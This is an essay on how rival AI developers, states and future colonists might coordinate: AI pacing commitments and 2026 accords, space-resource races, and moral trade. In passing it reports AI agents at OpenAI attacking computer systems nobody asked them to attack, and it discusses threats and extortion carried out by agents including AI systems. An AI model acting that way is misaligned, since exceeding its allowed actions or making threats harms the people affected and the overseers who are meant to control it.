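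The terms of a deal can be unequal as well as foolish. In the table above, a power with a 1% chance of winning gains from any deal that gives it more than 1.1 units, so it might rationally give up 99.9% of the future. Such a deal would make the stronger side's lead permanent without solving the problem of concentrated power.

The paper proposes requiring people to prove that they understand what they are signing, and letting courts or AI judges cancel deals that were clearly foolish when they were made. A law could also stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their claim to future resources. These safeguards would work better for individuals than for states. Nobody can test whether the United States understands a treaty, and if treaties could be cancelled for being unwise, a disappointed side would have an excuse to leave. For states, short agreements about particular resources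 look safer, although they provide less of the certainty that makes a deal valuable.

### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers who agreed not to race could still build AI systems that clashed later. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that developers can't safely leave this problem to the systems. Even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to reach a deal in the Cuban missile crisis. Two AIs that disagree about what is fair could look for a principle to settle it, but every principle would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the principle too.

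Human developers may find it easier to agree because they know less. They can see that a war between their systems would be terrible, without knowing which bargaining rule would favour their own. That makes their choice more like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. The Forethought argument also depends on uncertainty, since the two powers can agree on an even split only while neither is almost sure of winning. However, developers who are sure they will be ahead have less reason to compromise, and uncertainty won't lead people to agree if they have never thought about the problem.

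Torges sees two ways for developers to coordinate. They could build separate but compatible systems. For example, they might train both systems to maximise the same measure of joint welfare and punish cheating in the same way, agree on a procedure for settling high-stakes disputes, or give the people who train the systems the same instructions. Alternatively, they could build one system together, through anything from a shared project to a full merger.

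Torges tentatively prefers the joint system. Partners who build one system together won't have separate systems that could fight each other. A merger is also harder to abandon than a technical standard, and the partners no longer have to race each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capability, merging two of five teams would reduce the risk of disaster only from 80% to 75%, but merging all five would end the race. Making separate systems compatible would do nothing about the race, because two companies could adopt the same bargaining rules and still neglect safety to finish first.

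Developers are more likely to choose compatibility than a joint project, because it takes less effort. Once both have adopted the same standard, neither gains by leaving it, so they need little enforcement. A joint project needs managers, owners and a way to settle arguments about whose goals the system serves, so people inside the project would do some of the bargaining instead of machines. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged simply to solve a coordination problem. The partners behind CERN, Concorde and the International Space Station mostly wanted to share costs and expertise. The European Union is a partial exception. The Forethought paper notes that one explicit aim of its early members was to depend on each other so much that war would become harder to imagine.

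Timing also affects whether either plan works. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can see what it has built and adapt to it. In a close race, each must choose a design before seeing its rivals' choices, so the designs may clash, as when the two people in the concert game pick different composers. Developers could hold tournaments between their unreleased systems to find clashes early. A rule that every new system must be compatible with those already in use would also help, but it would reward whoever released first, since everyone else would have to adapt.

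### The delay at Anthropic

In late 2026, one leading developer slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay set out three steps:

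1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second requires the cooperation of other companies, and the third requires China's. The second also requires governments to take part, because the law may forbid competitors from making some of the agreements that would help most.

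In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable.

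In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it considers this figure slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while research into better methods continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that such a law would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

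These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only one benefit, the delay in capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a rival from stealing its model, it may also make the race less close. But others doubt that the company gave up much. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

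The race model partly supports the critics, since one careful team reduces the risk only a little. However, the model leaves out imitation, on which Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and those employers often become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Both effects seem real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

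Another of StanislavKrym's readers, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If a company thinks the future has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and only a 60% chance if someone else does, stopping alone would make a good future less likely by its own estimate. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company thinks this about itself, none of them will stop, even if all would prefer a slower race that had a 90% chance of going well. Dearnaley summarised Anthropic's position as asking everyone, including Anthropic, to slow down, while refusing to stop alone. An agreement that took effect only when the others joined would suit such a company, which would also learn which of its rivals felt the same way.

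### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Governments and companies did sign two agreements that autumn, but neither limits how fast anyone may go.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came first, on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the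 terms amounted to pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves.

The Élysée, the French president's office, published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. It acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised ways to shut their systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

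| | Who made the promise | What they promised | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | Anthropic | No pretraining of its next model before January | Its reputation |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Its reputation, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Public and political pressure |
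| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing and incident warnings | Public and political pressure |

Audits and evaluators could still make it easier to agree on a speed limit later, even though these arrangements don't include one. A company that hopes its rivals will keep a promise to wait 60 days needs someone inside those companies to check. The arrangements focus more on how careful companies are, which is the information an agreement needs, than on how capable their unreleased models are. But they may also let companies look responsible while they keep racing. The first audits could show which is closer to the truth.

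Almost none of this covers the race between countries. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't slow either side down. Amodei opposes a pause because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

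Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law that slowed only American companies could use up that lead, and any further delay would then depend on China slowing down too.

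## Could competition for space resources use up the future's value?

Nearly all the matter and energy that people or AI systems could ever use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it yet. If several groups set out to claim it at about the same time, each will have a reason to hurry. But hurrying uses up some of those resources, so the winners could have little left to enjoy even if they claim a great deal of territory.

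### Hanson's wildfire

The economist Robin Hanson worked out where such a race might lead, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a wave of colonists spreading outwards from one starting point. A spacecraft, or "seed", lands at an "oasis" such as a star and grows into a colony. When the colony has gathered enough resources, it launches seeds of its own towards oases further out. These are the main assumptions:

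- Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.
- Colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony chooses its own way of expanding.
- Nothing travels faster than light, technology has stopped improving, and oases are alike and evenly spread.
- The wave spreads for long enough that only the fastest colonists who can sustain their pace remain at its leading edge.

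At that edge, only one of a colony's seeds survives, on average, to found another colony. Suppose one seed in 100 survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies, while a rival that launches sooner, when it has only 100 seeds, founds one. The rival's line never grows, but it reaches each new oasis first, and the slower colony's descendants fall behind. A colony that launched even sooner would found less than one new colony on average, and its line would die out. So the colonists who stay in front are those who give up all their potential growth for speed.

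Colonies would also devote enormous resources to tougher seed ships. If only one ship in a trillion survived the journey, halving the danger per light-year would raise the odds to one in a million. Each tougher ship would then be worth a million ordinary ones, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to build it.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks" mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would ignore anything that took too long to exploit, perhaps including most of the light and mass of the stars. Those who fell behind could in principle settle and use what remained, but if they had inherited their ancestors' values, they would rush after the others. Hanson expected such a wave to leave "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds".

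Slower colonists with different values might follow and live on what the first wave left behind. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. Hanson did not analyse these later waves carefully, or ask what would happen if colonies coordinated, so we can't tell from his model how much value a race would destroy.

### How much could a race waste?

A standard economic model of contests, separate from Hanson's, illustrates how waste can grow with the number of rivals. Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If each spends 1, each expects to gain 50 − 1 = 49. If A raises its spending to 9 while B stays at 1, A has a 90% chance of winning and expects to gain 90 − 9 = 81. B then has a reason to spend more too. They stop when each spends 25, because either would expect to gain less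 by going up to 36 or down to 16. Together they have then spent 50, half the value of the prize.

With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

This is a bargaining failure because ten rivals who split the prize evenly without racing would get 10 each, ten times what each can expect from competing.

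The figures assume that extra spending always improves a competitor's own chances. In space, the speed of light sets a limit, and close to it more fuel may add almost no speed. If spending more than 5 didn't help A or B, each would spend 5 and expect to end up with 45. The waste in a real race would therefore depend on how many resources it takes to gain a noticeable lead, which nobody knows yet.

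### What selection might remove

Competition may also destroy some of what makes resources worth having. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom considers competition among digital minds. Minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules might outcompete the rest, until nobody is conscious. Leisure, humour and art might also disappear if they no longer helped anyone attract mates or win allies.

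Bostrom's remedy is global coordination strong enough to control evolution. This would require a singleton, his term for a single authority at the highest level, such as a world government. A singleton could change the rules so that people who spent time on things they valued no longer lost out to people who didn't.

The spread of farming is a precedent for this kind of loss. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

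This danger is easy to overlook today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably costs them money, yet no rival has conquered them for it. Assadi suspects that this freedom to make inefficient choices may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that the most competitive way of doing things at one stage has no time to spread everywhere before the next stage begins. If growth and invention eventually stopped, it would have time to.

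### Rivals that don't want to slow down

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of such races often conflate. The first is negative-sum competition, in which everyone does worse than under some available alternative. For example, two rivals that each use up half a galaxy to reach the next one sooner would both welcome an enforceable speed limit. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

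The other problem arises when competition favours agents with bad values and those agents don't want to stop competing. People who think this unlikely often rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies it to influence that people could later use for any purpose. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy, ships and security, so they can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy lives and the other paperclips. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for arguments and did not claim to have shown it was true.

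Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", a rival that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip AI would consider that crazy, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips.

In the contest over 100, suppose B is a locust that spends 64 and doesn't regard the spending as a loss. A's best reply is to spend 16, which gives it a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected gain of 20 − 16 = 4, compared with 25 against a rival like itself. If A also spent 64, it would have an even chance of winning, but it would spend more than the 50 it could expect to win.

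Carlsmith says it is impossible to coordinate with locusts to prevent the burning, but A might still be able to limit how much B burns. B wins the race four times in five in this example, so it might accept a guaranteed 85, leaving A with 15 instead of 4. B would burn its 85, and these terms are poor for A, but A would do better than in the race. No such deal would be possible if B wanted the race for its own sake.

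Locusts could arise without anyone deliberately building them. Carlsmith sees a general pressure in that direction, because agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake may gain an advantage over agents that want them for something else. Hanson's model shows how this could happen in space. The founders of the first colonies might all regret the race, but after many generations the colonists in front would be descended from those who had hurried most, and they might not regret it. A speed limit that everyone would have welcomed at the start could then have few supporters.

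Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to pick the values that make cooperation hardest. A locust world might also have some value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit each other, so they would probably be intelligent, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak would survive. Bostrom's fear of a universe without consciousness therefore depends partly on whether an efficient mind can do without consciousness, which is still unknown.

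### Other handicaps

Good values could also be at a disadvantage against less extreme rivals. Carlsmith notes that a good agent may refuse to lie or steal, and may have fragile human bodies to protect. It may also spend resources making sure its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. An agent that stops to ask whether its strategy causes suffering can fall behind one that doesn't. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but this is weak evidence that they could outcompete every other possible system.

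Caring about other people's survival can also weaken a bargaining position. Suppose A and B are equally strong. Each has a weapon with a 60% chance of winning it everything, which it values at 100, and a 40% chance of destroying everything. B would get no value from a world run by A, so it would rather use the weapon than give in. A would value a world run by B at 70, because people would be alive in it, so it would rather give in than use the weapon for an expected value of 60. If B threatens to use its weapon, A gives in, although A could have made the same threat.

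Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI that defers to them may have to respect those mistakes. People may also fail to understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that they don't need to understand the details, because they could ask an AI to gather resources and keep them in control, and let it work out how. This seems right if they can trust the AI, but Christiano also worried that many people would hand their resources to AI systems that didn't deserve that trust.

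### Travelling fast with good values

The most important reply to Hanson's picture is that colonists with good values may be able to expand almost exactly as fast as locusts. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, another co-author of the race model, who argued in 2012 that such colonists could do whatever locusts do until they had reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start to create happy lives.

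In the meantime, their self-replicating probes would need only extra instructions, which might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. On the 2.5-million-light-year journey to the Andromeda galaxy, it would arrive about 80 seconds late. Luck with dust and navigation would matter far more. By contrast, a locust that gained 1% in speed by burning everything behind it would arrive at Andromeda roughly 25,000 years early.

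Shulman's colonists could also burn resources whenever the extra speed made it worthwhile. This would consume a lot, but it would eventually end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Patient colonists would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they claim. Most of the territory is also near the edge of the reachable region. If the reachable galaxies filled a sphere evenly, colonists who burned everything until they had covered 79% of the distance to its edge would still have about half the galaxies left.

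But the colonists would have to stick to the plan for billions of years. Selection might favour those who kept putting off the happy lives until they forgot about them. Shulman thought probes could resist this better than animals can, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. Error correction protects a goal from accidental change, but a colony that could rewrite its own goals might still choose to.

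Under Shulman's argument, good values also get only a share of the universe. If locusts travel as fast as colonists with good values and start at the same time, they might claim half of it. Colonists who save resources for later must also be able to keep them, which depends on how easily a latecomer could take them by force.

### If defenders have the advantage

Beren Millidge, who warns that he isn't a physicist, argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that a well-prepared civilisation spread across a galaxy would be very hard to conquer. Attackers in Andromeda firing lasers at our galaxy would have to aim using light that is 2.5 million years old, and their beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A target that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then. Fast projectiles could steer towards their targets, but at 90% of the speed of light they would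 give the defenders more than 250,000 years' warning. A small push from a defensive laser might make a projectile miss.

Invading ships must carry the fuel they need to slow down on arrival, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The attackers' home galaxy can help speed the ships up, but nobody at the destination will help them stop. If a ship needs 99 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of equipment, the attackers must launch 100 tonnes to deliver one, while the defenders have a whole galaxy's industry at hand.

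If this is right, good colonists can keep what they claim without building enormous arsenals. But it doesn't answer Hanson, who already assumes that the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, and who leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend it. Secure ownership could even intensify the race for unclaimed galaxies, because whoever reached one first would keep it permanently.

One of Carlsmith's readers puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That 20% looks too low unless locusts also gain little from burning resources for speed. The same reader mentions two further dangers. One is that a race to launch probes would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. The other is that if physics allows vacuum decay, a change in the nature of empty space that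 would spread at nearly the speed of light, a small group might be able to destroy everything within its reach, whatever defences others had.

Assadi thinks it is unclear whether mature technology will favour defence. Phil Torres argued in Nautilus that spreading into space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, but a published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls his picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

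### Dividing space before anyone sets out

Racing to claim galaxies makes sense only if nobody already owns them. Hanson thought it would be hard to enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Nobody who sets out later will catch a cheat that left first at the highest practical speed.

Before the first launch, however, all the rivals from Earth may still be within reach of each other. Hanson (2008) later wrote that behaviour at the frontier would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Powers that agreed to share future resources, as in the deal between the United States and China described earlier, could include distant galaxies. They could inspect each other's probes before launch and require every probe to leave other parties' territory alone.

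This seems the most promising way to avoid the waste, because the parties could agree on it without sharing any values beyond a dislike of waste. But someone could still launch a probe in secret. A treaty would also need to bind groups that didn't exist when it was signed, including locusts that developed inside one party's territory.

### The power to prevent a race

Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If each had an even chance of coming about if the others didn't, the chance of getting none would be one in eight. Assadi offers no estimate, but argues that anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must be very confident of getting at least one.

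A government or treaty that kept locusts out of space would need alarming powers. It might have to forbid people from creating minds with certain values, or limit how fast colonies grow, reproduce or arm themselves. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The people in charge might be cruel or incompetent, or might use the threat of locusts as an excuse to crush any rival. Even well-meaning rulers could halt growth and discovery, as guilds and monopolies have done on a smaller scale.

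Restraint could also be a weakness against aliens who had not held back. Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are close enough for this to matter.

Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when locust-like values are involved. An authority could ban a few kinds of expansion and otherwise leave people free, much as states forbid private armies but allow private companies. It would still need to know about every launch, and that much information and force would make it hard to remove if it went wrong.

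If defences were strong enough that locusts in one galaxy couldn't conquer the next, the authority would be essential only while unclaimed territory remained within reach. After that, settled galaxies could safely ignore each other. If attack were easier than defence, a single hidden group could threaten everyone, and someone would have to keep watch for as long as anyone could build a ship.

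## Would people with different values trade their way to a good future?

A treaty that divided space could prevent a wasteful race, but each party would still use its share as it liked. If their values were very different, each might see little worth in what the others did with theirs. They could do better by trading, because something that matters a lot to one party may hardly matter to another.

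### Deals between people who disagree about morality

Moral trade is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice otherwise, and both think the deal makes the world better.

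People can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, and both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they send the money there. (Many people value what Oxfam does, which creates a different problem, since each may leave the others to pay.)

Both donors can still prefer the deal even if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two original gifts together to help their cause as much as an unopposed $500 would. They will still prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

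Such deals are rare today, and Ord attributes much of this to a lack of trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, although each could put down a deposit and lose it if they broke the deal. She would find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, and Paul may not know either. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop.

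In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik suggests further reasons why opposing donors don't cancel out their gifts. The charities may not be exactly opposed. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides medical services as well as lobbying for abortion rights. Donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

Some people have tried to build markets for moral trade. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such swaps. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to Republicans with donations to Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any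 trades, presumably because its legality was unresolved after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the question.

Ord thinks the potential gains from moral trade are large but doubts that they could match those from ordinary trade, without which there would be no cities or modern technology. The gains from moral trade might be much larger in a future where people could trade whole galaxies.

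### One galaxy for some, the rest for others

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asks whether people could reach a near-best future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. It gives several reasons to doubt that everyone will come to agree on what is best. People agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any goal. With better technology, they could pursue their ultimate goals directly, and a life designed for the most pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. People's aims could then diverge, just as two people who start from the same spot are still close together after walking 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

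If there is a moral truth, people may find it so alien that they ignore it. If there is no moral truth, even people who all want to maximise happiness could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best.

The essay therefore treats partial agreement as more promising. Some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, might reach the correct moral view and trade with everyone else. (Someone who doesn't believe in moral truth can read "the correct moral view" as "what I would believe after ideal reflection".) Summarizing the argument in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the most likely way to get close to the best future, though far from guaranteed.

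In the main example, most people want the common-sense utopia described earlier, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia and the second fills all the other accessible galaxies with happy lives, so both get nearly everything they want.

A small group could reach this arrangement without much power. Suppose the majority starts with 90% of every galaxy and the minority with 10%. The majority values the whole Milky Way at 99 and everything else at 1, while the minority values every galaxy equally, for a total of 100. Without trade, the majority gets 90 and the minority gets 10. If the minority trades its tenth of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, the majority gets 99 and the minority gets almost 100.

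Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources, which kinds of star system they prefer or how willing they are to take risks. Even if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cared a lot could pay the majority to improve it, if this cost little. According to the essay, superintelligent AI is likely to make trade easier by finding good deals and making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve much of Ord's first trust problem, but they can't show what someone would have done without them. They also depend on the parties overcoming the difficulties with inspection and commitment, which more capable AI may or may not remove.

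Two sides with different values can also both gain by compromising instead of fighting. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. They are racing to control the first AGI, and each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and variety than about the number of insects, and some might accept lifelike robots in place of animals. A compromise that removed most of the suffering and kept what the ecologists valued most could be worth 60 to each side.

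What each side gets in such a deal depends on how likely it would be to win without one. Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it. So when power is divided unjustly, moral trade can improve the outcome by everyone's standards without making the division fairer.

### When every extra galaxy counts

Trade achieves so much in the Milky Way example because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. Suppose instead that A and B control 50 galaxies each, and that both value every additional galaxy as much as the last. A wants to fill galaxies with blissful minds, and B wants to fill them with wise ones. If all galaxies are alike, neither gains by swapping them, and neither will give one up without getting something in return.

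They could still both gain from what the essay calls a "hybrid good", something that serves both views at once. Suppose a society of minds that are both blissful and wise would be 90% as good by A's standards as one devoted to bliss, and 90% as good by B's as one devoted to wisdom. If they filled all 100 galaxies with such societies, each would get 90 instead of 50. Both gain only if each side considers the hybrid more than half as good as its favourite.

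According to the essay, a hybrid that satisfies both sides is unlikely when their views value every extra unit of resources equally, because each may have a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy. Suppose one side wants bliss and the other wants wisdom. If the most efficient way to produce bliss requires minds too simple to be wise, a hybrid may be worth little to either side. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two groups that both care about worship but have different gods may find no activity that honours both gods. Either group could more easily strike a deal with environmentalists, who want something different.

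Some agents would turn down even a fair split. Tomasik imagines one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the value it could get from the whole, while a coin toss for everything would give it half on average, so it would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People also have sacred values, and offering them money to compromise on these can make them less willing to. They may be more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

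How much trade can achieve therefore depends on how many people will want ever more resources. Few people have cosmic ambitions today, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. They guess that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people who value every extra unit of resources equally as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would then make up one in 100 of the people competing for distant galaxies, and the other 99% would have other aims.

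Wealth could make such ambitions more common. Once people have everything they want on Earth, they may turn to desires that are never satisfied, such as collecting galaxies or building monuments to themselves. Billionaires' current giving provides little evidence that people would become more generous instead. The essay estimates their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return.

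People with different values have a reason to bargain early, before they become rich. A person of ordinary means might happily give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once they can afford that life anyway, others may have nothing inexpensive left to offer them.

### Paying to prevent harm

If Paul and Victoria fail to agree, they carry on as before. With a threat, one party first makes disagreement worse for the other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and Bob values the world as it is at 50. Alice commits to mistreating so many animals that Bob would value the world at 0, unless he gives her resources worth 20 to him. Giving in leaves Bob with 30, which is better than 0 but worse than the 50 he would have had without the threat.

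People with good values may be reluctant to make threats of their own, so they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carried a threat out. Carried-out threats could do far more damage. Suppose that 99% of resources go to good ends and 1% to carrying out threats, and count each unit of good as 1:

| How heavily each threatened unit counts | Good | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
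| As much as a unit of good | 99 | −1 | 98 |
| 10 times as much | 99 | −10 | 89 |
| 100 times as much | 99 | −100 | −1 |

In the last row, the future is slightly worse than nothing, although almost all resources went to good ends. Harm could count this heavily because suffering matters more than happiness, or because the same resources can produce much more harm than good. A threatener has a strong incentive to look for whatever causes the most harm per unit of resources.

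MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much moral weight as goods. With those weights, carrying out threats would have to use 9% to 20% of all resources to cancel out the good. That is less alarming than the last row, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many threats people or AI systems would carry out. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into the issue in depth, and that researchers publish little about it partly because spreading the ideas could encourage threats.

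Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements might reduce the harm from threats that fail. Laws might prevent some threats, but today's laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover everything that could destroy value. MacAskill suspects it is hard to define threats objectively. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her.

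### Which moral views could get what they want?

Whether trade leads to a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best, depends partly on what is valuable. *Convergence and Compromise* separates moral views by whether value has an upper limit, how much bads count, and whether limits apply to the combined total of goods and bads or to each separately. Suppose a view limits each separately, so that all the good in the universe can add up to no more than 100 and all the bad to no less than −100. A very large future with plenty of both would reach both limits and total zero, however much the good exceeded the bad.

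These are the essay's conclusions, assuming that people devote a small but meaningful share of resources to carrying out threats:

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bads count about as much as goods | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and bads count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
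| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads count about as much as goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless hybrid goods work well | Much the same |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads count much more | Unlikely | Still unlikely without good hybrids |

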